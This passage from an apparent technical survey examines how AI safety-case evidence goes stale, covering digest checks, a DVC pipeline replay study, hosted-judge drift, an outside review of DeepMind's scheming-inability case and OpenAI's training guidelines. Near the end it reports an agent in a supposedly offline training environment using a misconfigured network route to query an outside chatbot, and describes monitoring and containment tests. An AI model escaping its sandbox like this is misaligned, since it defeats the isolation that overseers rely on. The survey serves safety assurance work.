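The smaller model did better with EA-Graph in all seven projects. The larger model could usually reconstruct the answer without the records, so the test couldn't show whether they helped it. In 13 of the 14 sessions with EA-Graph, the model reported exactly the list that the digest comparison produced. In the remaining session, its reasoning led it to discard most of a correct list, and it scored 0.364.

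These results support tracking freshness with small, precise digests. They are of little use for judging the evidence grades, because every fact in the test was graded "proven". Hsu and colleagues defined the other two grades but did not implement them.

### From code to evaluation results

To apply the cone hash to G5, a developer would have to start from the summary of results and cover the whole closure of its manifest. A digest of the deployed model and everything it depends on would stay the same if the judge were replaced, because the judge and the task set are not part of the model, just as tests are not part of the code they test. The G5 digest should also cover the text of context C5, which sets the standard of proof.

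*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that binds an evaluation result to its inputs in this way. The evaluation runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and can sign a statement about the software it is running. The signed statement contains the result and digests of the model, the test code and the dataset. When users later query the model in a similar environment, the software compares the loaded model's digest with the audited one and stops if they differ. This check provides a reliable record of which model is in use, which a history of past runs lacks.

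*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) used a similar environment to test a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private benchmark prompts. Outsiders couldn't inspect some of Google's code, nor could they rebuild the exact operating system from its published source to confirm its digest. If nobody outside the company can examine the software, a digest can show that it hasn't changed, but not what it does.

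Most developers access another company's judge model through an online service, so they can't compute a digest of its weights. They can record only the model's name, which would not reveal the silent updates that Chishti and colleagues warn about. Hsu and colleagues note this risk for one of their own models, whose identifier has no date.

Signing records doesn't remove the need to compare digests. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a protocol in which an AI agent backs up its messages with signed records that it can't alter. In a test with 712 false messages, the receiver accepted only 10, and all 10 relied on stale evidence. In five of them, a test suite had passed, the code had changed and the suite had then failed, but the sender cited the genuine record of the earlier pass. Ghosh's design for a later version would record a digest of the tested code, which the receiver could compare with a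 digest of the code it was about to use.

### Fresh evidence that is not good enough

If a newly computed digest matches the recorded one, the inputs are unchanged. Scores can still vary from run to run. Schnabl and colleagues measured accuracies from 48.6% to 52.6% for one compressed Llama model on the same benchmark.

A matching digest also doesn't show that the test was adequate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark released in August 2024. The audited problems were chosen because an OpenAI model often failed them, and at least 59.4% of them had material flaws, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. All the leading models examined could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which suggests that this material was in their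 training data. These findings changed how strongly a benchmark score could support a claim, without changing the problems' digests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted that recommendation in July 2026 after finding flaws in it too. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* puts the share of broken tests at almost 30%.

Re-running an evaluation for each new model keeps the evidence fresh but doesn't solve this problem, because each model might have seen more of the tasks in training. Tests that reject correct solutions cause the opposite error, making a model look less capable than it is. For G5, this error would be more dangerous, because the evaluation would count successful attacks as failures and the claim would appear to hold.

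Evidence can also become inadequate when a new requirement is added. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) gives the example of a Pong game with a new requirement that horizontal speed be at least half of total speed. The measured ratio was 0.481, so the game failed the requirement, but all 21 existing tests still passed because none of them covered it. The tests were still good evidence for the old requirements.

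A safety case could use EA-Graph's two marks to record such discoveries. After an audit like OpenAI's, the evaluation would still be marked fresh, but its separate adequacy mark would drop, making the claims that depend on it suspect. Somebody would have to enter the audit's findings by hand, because comparing digests would show no change.

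## When the recorded dependencies are incomplete

All the methods so far compare a change with a list of inputs. If an input is missing from the list, they don't flag changes to it, and the old evidence still counts as support for its claim. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, an October 2026 study by Atanu Mukhopadhyay and Shravya Reddy Nalla, sets out the conditions under which a team can safely reuse evidence and measures how often public machine-learning projects break the most important one.

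### Six conditions for a valid record

In this study, a control is a check that a system must pass before release, such as a fairness test or a security scan. Running a control produces a signed evidence record. The organisation's policy lists the mandatory controls for each level of risk. It also gives each control a contract, which states the control's declared dependencies, the maximum age of its evidence and who may sign it.

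After a change, a program called the planner selects which controls to run again. A separate program, the gate, decides whether the release can go ahead. The gate never reads the planner's output, so a faulty planner can cause extra work or delays but cannot make the gate approve a release.

The gate accepts a record only if it meets six conditions:

1. The signature is genuine and belongs to somebody authorised to sign for that control.
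2. The record matches the control's current contract.
3. The record comes from the same deployment context, meaning the same intended use, setting and risk level.
4. The record lists exactly the declared dependencies, and each digest matches the version in the proposed release.
5. The record is no older than the maximum age.
6. The control passed.

The release needs a valid record for every mandatory control, and it must name the policy currently in force.

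In the constructed example, the control behind goal G5 would be the evaluation on 400 cyberattack tasks. The third condition would stop the developer from applying a result obtained for an internal research tool to a public product, even if the model and every other file were identical.

### Four conditions for reaching the same decision

A valid record doesn't guarantee that a new run would give the same result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that reusing valid records leads to the same release decision as rerunning every control if four further conditions hold:

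1. Each control's declared dependencies include everything that can change its outcome.
2. Every declared dependency has a digest, or the policy has an explicit rule for treating two versions as equivalent.
3. Each control always reaches the same decision from the same declared inputs, or old and new runs use the same statistical decision rule.
4. The gate enforces the requirements for release.

Write D(k) for the declared dependencies of control k, and D\*(k) for the smallest set of inputs that can change its outcome. The first condition is then

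D\*(k) ⊆ D(k)

The proof considers each control in turn. A control without a valid record must run under either approach. If a control has a valid record, its declared inputs are unchanged, and the first condition ensures that nothing else can affect the outcome. The third condition then ensures that a new run would produce the same decision. The gate therefore receives the same set of decisions under either approach.

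Suppose the contract for G5's evaluation omits the judge, and the developer replaces judge 1.0 with judge 2.0. The gate receives the same signature, contract, context, listed digests, age and result as it would if the developer had kept judge 1.0, so it must give the same answer. Stronger signatures or stricter comparisons would not help, because the gate has no record of the judge to compare.

As a partial defence, the planner reruns every mandatory control when a changed artifact appears in no control's list. This would protect G5 if the release's list of artifacts included the judge and no control had declared it. But if the contract for the outside firm's evaluation, Sn6, declared the judge, the planner would rerun only that evaluation and reuse the outdated record for G5.

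### Nine manipulations and three gates

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built the gate and compared it with two weaker designs. One relies on the planner's schedule and releases the system if every scheduled control passed. The other checks that each mandatory control has a signed, passing record and that the release names the current policy.

| Manipulation or fault | Trusts the planner | Checks signatures | Full gate |
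|---|---|---|---|
| Planner skips a control that should run again | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Evidence comes from another deployment | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Somebody edits a failing result to "pass" | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| Model team signs its own result | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Evidence has expired | Blocked | Released | Blocked |
| Policy changes before release | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
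| Team declares a lower risk level | Released | Released | Blocked |
| A mandatory control never ran | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| An undeclared dependency changes | Released | Released | Released |

The full gate blocked eight of the nine. In the other scenarios, all three gates correctly released two systems with legitimately reused evidence and blocked one that had failed a control.

In the ninth scenario, somebody changed the definition of the groups that a fairness test compares. The test's contract didn't list that definition, so the old result still met all six conditions.

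The eight successes mainly confirm that the program enforces its rules, since each of those manipulations breaks a rule that the gate checks. The test also assumed that nobody had stolen a signing key and that authorised signers reported what they measured.

### Replaying the history of 714 pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied projects that use DVC (Data Version Control), a tool for running machine-learning pipelines, to find out how often the ninth scenario occurs. A DVC project divides its work into stages, such as preparing data, training and evaluation, and a configuration file lists each stage's command, dependencies, parameters and outputs. DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or one of its declared dependencies or parameters has changed. According to DVC's manual, a stage's code should read only its declared dependencies.

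DVC can't tell whether a stage's code uses files that the stage doesn't declare, because the stage's command can run any program in any language and DVC doesn't look inside it. *February ’21 Community Gems* (O'Brien, 2021) gives the example of a stage that runs prepare.py, which imports module.py. If the stage declares only prepare.py and somebody edits module.py, DVC reports that nothing has changed and returns the old result.

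On 13 October 2026, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla searched for public repositories and found 3,524 candidates. Of these, 2,130 had a DVC pipeline in the main directory, and 2,087 could still be copied. Three filters, fixed before anyone looked at the results, narrowed the set further:

- at least two stages (1,880 left);
- at least one Python stage whose code the analysis could find (1,644 left);
- at least ten commits to analyse (726 left).

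Removing copies of the same project left 714 pipelines with 38,083 commits. The median pipeline had 4 stages and 23 commits.

For each commit, the replay used a program to work out which stages DVC would have rerun and which it would have reused, without running any of these pipelines. The program then compared the answer with a static reference, which is a list of dependencies found by reading the code without running it. The reference for a stage includes the stage's script, every local Python module the script imports directly or indirectly, and the configuration files that the code names. The list of imported modules resembles the dependency cone in Assay. Changes to comments and formatting don't count, and a changed setting counts only if its name appears in the stage's code.

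The reference misses modules that the code chooses at run time, files whose paths the code computes, and data outside the repository. It can also include irrelevant dependencies, because a stage may import a module without using the part that changed.

### Work avoided and changes missed

Following the declared dependencies avoided 83.4% of stage runs. In 71% of commits, no stage had to run again.

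In 3.3% of commits (95% interval: 2.4% to 4.5%), DVC would have reused at least one stage whose code or configuration had changed. These commits came from 218 pipelines, or 31% of the total. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also ran their gate on these histories, using at most 400 commits per project. The gate released all 1,237 commits in that set where DVC would have reused a changed stage.

The lists were often incomplete despite the low rate. In the latest version of each project, 54% of the 3,969 Python stages omitted at least one local code file that they needed, and 6% omitted the script they run. An omission causes trouble only when somebody changes the omitted file without also changing a declared one.

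The 3.3% rate is also averaged over commits that were unlikely to cause stale reuse. About 18% of commits changed only documentation, and none of those led to stale reuse. Among commits that changed code, the rate was 8.9%. The replay also compares each commit only with the one before it, so it counts a missed change once, even if the old result stays in use for the next 20 commits. The share of commits that rest on an outdated result is therefore probably higher than 3.3%.

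Evaluation stages were the most exposed:

| Type of stage | Reused results that were stale | Share of all stale reuses |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 4.9% | 29% |
| Training | 2.8% | 18% |
| Data preparation | 2.0% | 32% |
| Other | 1.7% | 21% |

Evaluation stages accounted for 15% of all stage runs and reuses but 29% of the stale ones. This matters for safety cases because they cite evaluation results as evidence. The classification of stages is rough because it relies on words such as "test", "score" and "report" in a stage's name or command.

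A stale result isn't necessarily a wrong one. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla took a random sample of 40 commits with stale reuse and examined the changes by hand:

- In 14 (35%), the missing dependency was real and the change plausibly altered the output.
- In 22 (55%), the dependency was real but the change was harmless, such as an extra log message or an unused constant.
- In 4 (10%), the analysis was mistaken. A shared script named a file of results but did not read it.

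The reused output was plausibly wrong in about 1.2% of all commits (35% of the 3.3%), or roughly one in 85. The sample was small, and the 95% interval around the 35% runs from 22% to 50%, which would put the share of all commits between 0.7% and 1.7%.

The 14 changes include a rewritten system prompt and new generation settings for language-model agents in a benchmark. If the recorded dependencies of a safety evaluation had the same omission, the developer would report the old agent's results as evidence about the new one.

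### Property values in Cook County

One of the 714 pipelines, *model-res-avm*, belongs to the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which uses a machine-learning model to produce initial assessed values for homes. According to the documentation, users can run the whole pipeline with one DVC command, and each stage will run only if necessary. Each stage runs an R script, but until August 2024 the dependency lists included the data and parameters and not these scripts.

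On 24 January 2024, a developer corrected the evaluation script by replacing the function pmin with pmax. The script was supposed to keep zero and negative estimates out of the statistics by raising them to 1. Instead, pmin lowered every estimate above 1 to 1, so a home valued at $300,000 would have entered the calculation as 1.

One of the statistics was the coefficient of dispersion, which measures how consistently an office values property. Each home has a ratio of estimated value to sale price. According to a report on the Cook County Assessor's website, the coefficient is the average percentage by which these ratios differ from the median ratio, and it should be between 5% and 15% in a jurisdiction this large. If every estimate is 1, each ratio is 1 divided by the sale price, so the coefficient measures how much sale prices vary rather than how good the estimates are.

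After the correction, DVC would have kept the old statistics because no declared dependency had changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024 (31%), including 50 cases in the evaluation stage. The maintainers then added each script to its stage's dependencies, and the next 141 commits had no stale reuse.

These counts show what DVC would have done if somebody had run it after every commit, so they don't establish that the office relied on outdated statistics. The documentation explains how to force a stage to run, and training a new model would have changed the evaluation's declared inputs and caused it to run anyway. The zero after August 2024 may be an undercount because the analysis traces imports only in Python. For these R stages, it could check the main script but probably not any other R files that the script loads.

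### Three successful re-runs out of forty

Reading a change can suggest that a stage's output would differ, but only running the stage can confirm it. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found 124 flagged cases, in 39 projects, where the stage could run offline, without special hardware and with only the repository's data. They sampled 40 of these and ran each stage twice on the version before the change and once on the version after it.

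| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Output changed | 1 |
| Output stayed the same | 2 |
| Stage worked before the change and failed after it | 1 |
| The two runs before the change gave different outputs | 4 |
| Stage could not run or produced no declared output | 32 |

The changed output came from a pipeline that predicts which customers will leave. Somebody had added 13 features to a settings file that the stage read but didn't declare, and the new run produced a different data table. One of the two unchanged outputs probably came from the same kind of analysis error as in the audit.

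Three comparisons are too few to estimate how often stale reuse gives a wrong result, so the figure of 1.2% still depends on the researchers' reading of the code. Five stages failed because they needed a file that no declared dependency provides, and five failed because they needed a software package that the project never listed.

Public repositories are also an uncertain guide to company practice. Many contain coursework or personal projects, and only 22 of the 714 had five or more stars on GitHub. In those 22, the rate of stale reuse was 3.0%, with an interval from 0.6% to 10.3%. The data covers commits rather than releases, and a company might rerun everything before releasing a product. Companies may also declare their dependencies more or less carefully than hobbyists, and the sample can't be used to tell which. It also excludes teams that have never written a dependency list.

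### The cost of each remedy

The replay also tested stricter rules for deciding which stages to rerun. Under the rule in the last column below, any change to the software environment, such as a new package version, counts as a change to every Python stage.

| Rule | Stages run | Stale reuse from code or settings | Stale reuse including environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared dependencies only | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
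| Add all local imports | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imports and environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after an unexplained change | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything every time | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Adding imports is the most efficient step, because it removes most of the stale reuse from code and settings with only 1.8 percentage points more work. Adding the environment increases the work by another 7.8 points. Some of that work is unnecessary, since many package updates don't affect a given stage, but a program that only reads the code can't determine which ones do. Rerunning everything after an unexplained change takes far more work than adding imports and the environment, with the same measured error.

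The 0.4% figure makes import analysis look better than it is, because the same analysis supplies most of the reference. If the analysis misses a module, that module is missing from both the rule's output and the reference, so no error is counted in the replay. The errors that are counted come from settings that the code reads by name.

Sampled re-execution can find omissions of any kind. The team reruns a random share of the reused stages and compares the new outputs with the old ones. In simulations that reran 10% of reused stages, adding each missing dependency when it was found reduced commits with stale reuse by only 22%. Switching the whole project to import analysis after the first discovery reduced them by 55%, and using import analysis from the start reduced them by 87%. The first two figures assume that every missed change alters the output. If only 35% do, as in the audit, those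 two reductions fall to 12% and 41%.

Sampling at this rate also costs more than import analysis. Since teams reuse 83.4% of stage results, rerunning a tenth of those adds about 8 percentage points of work. It is slow to find a particular omission, too. If a team reruns a share ρ of its reused controls, an omission that affects n releases goes unnoticed with probability

(1 − ρ)ⁿ

With ρ = 10%, a developer needs 29 affected releases to have a 95% chance of finding the omission. At one such release a month, that is almost two and a half years. A developer with few releases would need to rerun a much larger share, and would still do better to add the imports first.

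Another option is to record what a program uses while it runs. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) applies this idea to ordinary software. It distinguishes missing dependencies, which lead to outdated programs, from redundant ones, which cause unnecessary rebuilding. Its tool, EChecker, monitors the builds that follow each commit to help identify their actual dependencies. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla likewise suggest filling in contracts automatically, using import analysis and records of what each job read.

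For an AI evaluation, such a record could include every file the program opened and every online service it contacted. It would show that the grading step had called a judge model, even if nobody had declared one. It would miss any file that the program reads only in cases that didn't arise during that run, and it would not show whether the online service was still running the same model.

### Judge models behind a fixed name

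A hosted judge breaks the second condition for safe reuse because the developer can record only its name. Suppliers differ in what they guarantee about that name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights and configuration behind a model ID will stay fixed, but that updates to the surrounding systems, such as request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Some older Claude models also have shorter aliases that point to the newest dated version. Google moves its "latest" names to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email, and says its stable models "usually don't change".

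A developer should therefore record the most specific ID available and the date of each run. Even so, a change in a safety classifier could affect G5. If the classifier started blocking transcripts that describe cyberattacks, the judge might return no verdict on them. A script that counts only verdicts of "successful" would then treat the blocked transcripts as failed attacks, and the model would look safer than before.

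Changing the model can have much larger effects. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of research proposals, 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30% changed. If a supplier made such a switch without changing the model's name, every record would still appear valid.

One cautious response is to treat the judge as changed every time. DVC's "always_changed" setting makes a stage run whenever somebody runs the pipeline. For G5, this would mean regrading 400 stored transcripts each time, which is practical for one evaluation but perhaps not for hundreds.

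The developer can instead have the judge regrade a fixed set of items at intervals and look for differences. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this with essay grading. All five version changes in the study made the judge stricter or more lenient, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

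If people have also graded the items, the items can help separate a change in the judge from a change in the system under test. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge repeatedly regrade a fixed set of human-graded items while it grades new output. The tested system does not affect the fixed items, so a shift in the judge's grades for them suggests that the judge has changed.

Li simulated a silent update by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 fixed items and one regrade for every five new items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 fixed items and one regrade for every 20 new items, it detected only 7% of the switches on each dataset. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new grade, a common alternative, raised false alarms in 75% of runs on the first dataset when nothing had changed,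 because each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm.

These methods test for a shift in average grades, but G5 can lose its support if as few as four verdicts change. If four of the 400 transcripts would get a different verdict, a random set of 20 has an 81% chance of containing none of them, and a set of 200 has a 6% chance. The developer should therefore regrade all 400 before relying on G5 again, and use a smaller set with many borderline cases for routine checks in between.

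### Random results and human graders

The third condition allows for random results if old and new runs use the same statistical decision rule, such as the 5% limit for G5. But the same rule can give different decisions on different runs, so a developer who reruns the evaluation sometimes loses G5 by chance, while one who reuses the stored result always keeps it.

When an evaluation's output varies by chance between runs, reusing a stored result and re-running the evaluation can at best be equally likely to lead to each decision, and only if the stored result was not the best of several attempts. In sampled re-execution, a different output no longer proves that a dependency is missing, so the developer has to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

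Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its grades less random, but often not fully consistent. In Sunkavalli's study, the temperature setting explained 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated grades, depending on the judge. Only one judge became completely consistent at temperature 0.

People who grade transcripts have no digest either. A record can include the version of the grading guide, the date, and a code that identifies each grader without giving their name. The Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's study each came with one set of human scores and no information about who had given them. If one of those graders had been careless, nobody could have found the affected scores.

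Two trained human graders scored each of Sunkavalli's English essays. Their average scores differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the judge models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. On individual essays, however, the two graders' scores correlated at only 0.62 to 0.77. Replacing one trained grader with another may therefore hardly change an average but still change enough individual verdicts to matter for G5.

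The policy could treat two groups of graders as equivalent if they use the same guide and agree closely enough on a shared set of transcripts. That set should include the kinds of attack that are hardest to judge, because agreement on obvious failures is weak evidence of agreement on the cases that decide the claim. People's standards can also change over time, and Li warns that fixed human grades then become a less reliable reference for the judge until somebody renews them. To detect this, the developer can mix a few old transcripts into each new batch without identifying them to the graders. If the graders no longer agree with the earlier verdicts, the evidence from both periods needs review.

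## What frontier AI safety cases record today

Software can flag claims automatically only if the safety case identifies the tested system, links each claim to its tests, and states which changes require the argument to be reviewed again. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have only begun to write safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate about them "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

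In May 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the more explicit examples, a safety case for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The closest earlier work they know of is a pair of reviews by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk.

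### How the outside review worked

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging assurance cases until no credible doubt could change the conclusion. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts.
2. The team checked its scope, including its purpose, the system it covers, where people use that system and how long the case stays valid.
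3. They drew their own model of the system, because DeepMind had not published one.
4. They worked out how such a system could cause severe harm.
5. They weighed the evidence and looked for counterexamples.
6. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

Each doubt has a label that matches the claim it challenges. For example, D1.2.1.1-2 is the second doubt about claim C1.2.1.1. A program could use labels like these to trace from a reported problem to the claims above it, following the York rules.

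DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues describe their review as a first response to a published case, without the back-and-forth of a fuller review.

The reviewers saw only what DeepMind had published, so the company may have internal records that would fill some of the gaps. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as a research example. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, which may be too strict for a research paper. Bloomfield helped to develop Assurance 2.0, so the reviewers' standard was partly their own. Barrett and colleagues praise the case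 for its clear argument and open-source evaluations, and they attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

### Blanks in the published argument

| What automatic flagging needs | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| The exact system that the claim is about | "AI model X in deployment Y", with neither letter filled in |
| The parts of that system | No statement of whether it includes the scaffold, memory, tools or safeguards |
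| A test for each safety requirement | Detailed evaluations, but no links to requirements or confidence targets |
| A reason why each result supports its claim | Evidence directly under claims, with no argument in between |
| Changes that reopen the case | Validity for "immediate successors" within four months |

To check whether the evidence still matches the deployed system, a program must compare the model versions that were evaluated with the version that is deployed. The evaluated versions are available, but the argument has only placeholders for the deployed one. The scope of "Deployment Y" is also unclear. DeepMind says that the case covers internal deployment, which could mean deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

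The model that the reviewers drew for themselves has eleven components:

| Part of the system | Components |
|---|---|
| People | Whoever sets the tasks; whoever reviews and approves the work |
| Orchestration | Agent scaffold; prompt and context assembly; memory |
| Inference | The language model |
| Safety controls | Access policy; monitors; logging; incident response |
| Tools | The gateway through which the model runs code and calls other software |

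Barrett and colleagues say that DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model. Elsewhere they say the evaluations "mainly" tested the model, which is probably fairer, since DeepMind lists better scaffolding among the things that could make its results out of date.

An accurate input manifest for those evaluations would therefore leave out most of the deployed system. If Google gave its internal agents a larger memory, no manifest would contain an older version of that memory, so the change would not trigger a flag. The memory doesn't belong in the manifest, because it was not an input to the test. The safety case needs a separate list of what runs in deployment, attached as a context, and a claim that the differences between that list and the manifest don't matter. A change to the memory would then cast doubt on that claim but not on the test result.

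### Tests without targets

Barrett and colleagues expect a safety case to connect each safety requirement to the test that shows the system meets it, along with the statistical confidence required. Without this information, software can report that a result is old and start a new run, but it can't determine whether the new result is good enough. Goal G5 in the constructed example sets a 5% limit that a program can check. Without such a target, a person has to judge the result after every re-run, and may judge differently each time.

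DeepMind claims that its test tasks reflect the ability a model would need in real situations. The reviewers found evidence placed directly under this claim, without an argument for why it was sufficient. If DeepMind replaced half the tasks, someone would have to make that argument again for the new set, because no score could show that the evidence was sufficient. If the safety case records the argument as its own element, the flag can be attached to it.

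The diagram and the text also differ. The text limits the argument to severe harm through scheming and describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of it. The diagram's top claim is that the model "could not" cause severe harm even if misaligned. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that human oversight would prevent other kinds of severe harm. A developer who linked evaluation logs to the diagram would be linking them to a stronger claim than most of the paper defends.

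The safety case does not define "severe harm". The reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. In GSN, this definition would be a context element.

### Four months of validity

DeepMind's four-month limit works like the validity windows described earlier, but it deliberately extends the evidence to models created after the tests. A version check, by contrast, would flag the first successor model on the day it arrived.

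The reason for the extension, according to the model card, is that DeepMind sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if a model stays below one, the models it develops before the next regular test should stay below the dangerous level. This safety margin holds only if models improve no faster than DeepMind assumed when it set the threshold. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer is working to improve planning, creativity and awareness of context because these make a product more useful, while the safety case depends on the model being weak at some of these abilities.

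They recommend that a safety case list its re-evaluation triggers, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats. It should also state the model version, deployment context and capability levels for which it holds. A developer could grade the response to each trigger, as R-BED does.

The published documents already contain several triggers in another form. DeepMind names doubts that could undermine its argument, including weaker oversight of AI systems than of people. The reviewers suggest limiting the claim to deployments with specified oversight mechanisms and not applying the safety case where those are missing. A program could check part of that condition, such as whether the monitor named in the safety case is running.

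The review took three months, while the case was supposed to hold for four, and it appeared almost a year after the case did. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review cycle is possible. Outside reviewers can't repeat four person-months of work for every new model, but if they had a record of what changed, they could review only the affected claims.

### A pipeline for safety cases that keep changing

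The template paper *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Sung Une Lee and colleagues at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and the University of Ottawa, includes a pattern for systems that developers update and redeploy repeatedly. It appeared in January 2026. The paper proposes embedding its templates in a continuous evaluation pipeline that links claims to live metrics, and describes three pieces of software that would share the work:

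- The builder helps a developer write a versioned safety case. It imports the results of risk assessments, tests and monitoring, and updates the case after each round of design or testing. It keeps each risk traceable to the control that addresses it and to the results that show whether the control works.
- The validator helps a government body or an accredited third party check that the case is complete and consistent, that the evidence is authentic and that the controls still work.
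- The registry stores approved versions, so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes between versions.

The builder nearly links evaluation results directly to claims. The paper presents the pipeline as a design for how these parts would fit together and illustrates the templates with a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders.

If the builder only replaces old scores with new ones, the safety case will always look current, even when the new scores no longer support its claims. The builder also has to mark each affected claim as suspect until somebody has checked the new result. Having different people control the builder and the validator reduces this risk, provided that the validator checks each new version before people rely on it.

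Lee and colleagues also point out that an organisation whose application relies on another company's model can't freeze the configuration it tested, because the supplier may update the model without notice. If twenty agencies kept safety cases for applications built on the same model in a shared registry, rather than in separate records, one report of an update could flag all twenty cases, including those whose owners had not noticed the update.

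### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practices. Developers would make the safety argument earlier than in DeepMind's approach, while the model is still changing with every training step.

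The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports several guidelines that bear on evidence:

- The developer keeps records of all agent interactions in reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal deployment, in a form that nobody can alter.
- Somebody from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
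- Auditors get enough access to verify that the case is sound.
- The developer has a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

The last of these is a re-evaluation trigger with a consequence attached. Barrett and colleagues could not find one in DeepMind's case. To carry it out, OpenAI would need to know which runs a given flaw affects, which requires a record of the environment, tools and software used in each run. Without that record, the safe course is to pause everything. Unalterable records let investigators go back and check what happened, but they don't show which claim relies on which log.

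The Chinese outlet 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), reports a further guideline that comes closer to a provenance graph. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the training process should make it easy to identify everything the developer used the model for, such as generating data or grading, so that the developer can remove the effects of its outputs.

This is the query from judge 1.0 to the goals, with a broader starting point. Suppose that model A graded the results of one evaluation and also wrote training examples for model B. One path runs from A through the scores to a claim in the safety case. Another runs from A through the training data to B, and then to everything B has graded or written since. A search that followed only evaluation inputs would miss the second path, but one that followed both might return nearly every recent model, because developers often train new models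 partly on the output of older ones. The developer would then have to estimate how much A's examples influenced B, which isn't possible from a graph that records only that B was trained on them.

OpenAI's guideline therefore covers loss of confidence in a model that hasn't changed, which a version number wouldn't show. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has begun following the recommendations and expects to keep adjusting them.

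### One model in three settings

OpenAI followed the guidelines in November with a document called "Managing frontier AI risk". The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes its three stages:

| Stage | Where the model runs | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Outside isolation, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
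| External deployment | Products for individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model enters the next stage. This supplies some of the detail missing from "deployment Y". The same model file appears in three contexts, and a result that depends on isolation is no longer supported when the model moves to the context in the second row, even though the file's digest is unchanged. OpenAI also reviews warnings from internal use again before a public release, so evidence from one stage is used in the decision about the next.

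### When the recorded configuration is false

All of this assumes that the record of the environment is accurate. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI found that the record was wrong for a training environment that should have had no internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞, a network settings error left a narrow route open, and an agent working on a training task used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes. A person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added blocks at two independent layers.

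An evaluation can run in the same kind of environment. Its record might list "network access: none", copied from a settings file. The file would have the right digest, the version would be current, and the list of dependencies could be complete. Every check described so far would pass even if the machine had network access, because the checks only compare records with each other.

The effect of an accidental connection depends on the claim. If G5's cyberattack tasks had run with one, the model might have looked up solutions and succeeded more often. That would make G5 harder to support, so the error would be on the safe side. If a safety case instead claimed that the environment keeps the model contained, the same mistake would undermine that claim.

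A developer can reduce this risk by testing the environment and storing the result as separate evidence. Before and after each evaluation, a program inside the environment could try to reach the outside and record whether it failed. The test has to cover unusual routes, since one that only tried to open a web page might well have passed in the September incident. OpenAI uses a more demanding test, in which its strongest models search for ways out. Its monitoring also now stops a job automatically if a model reaches the internet.

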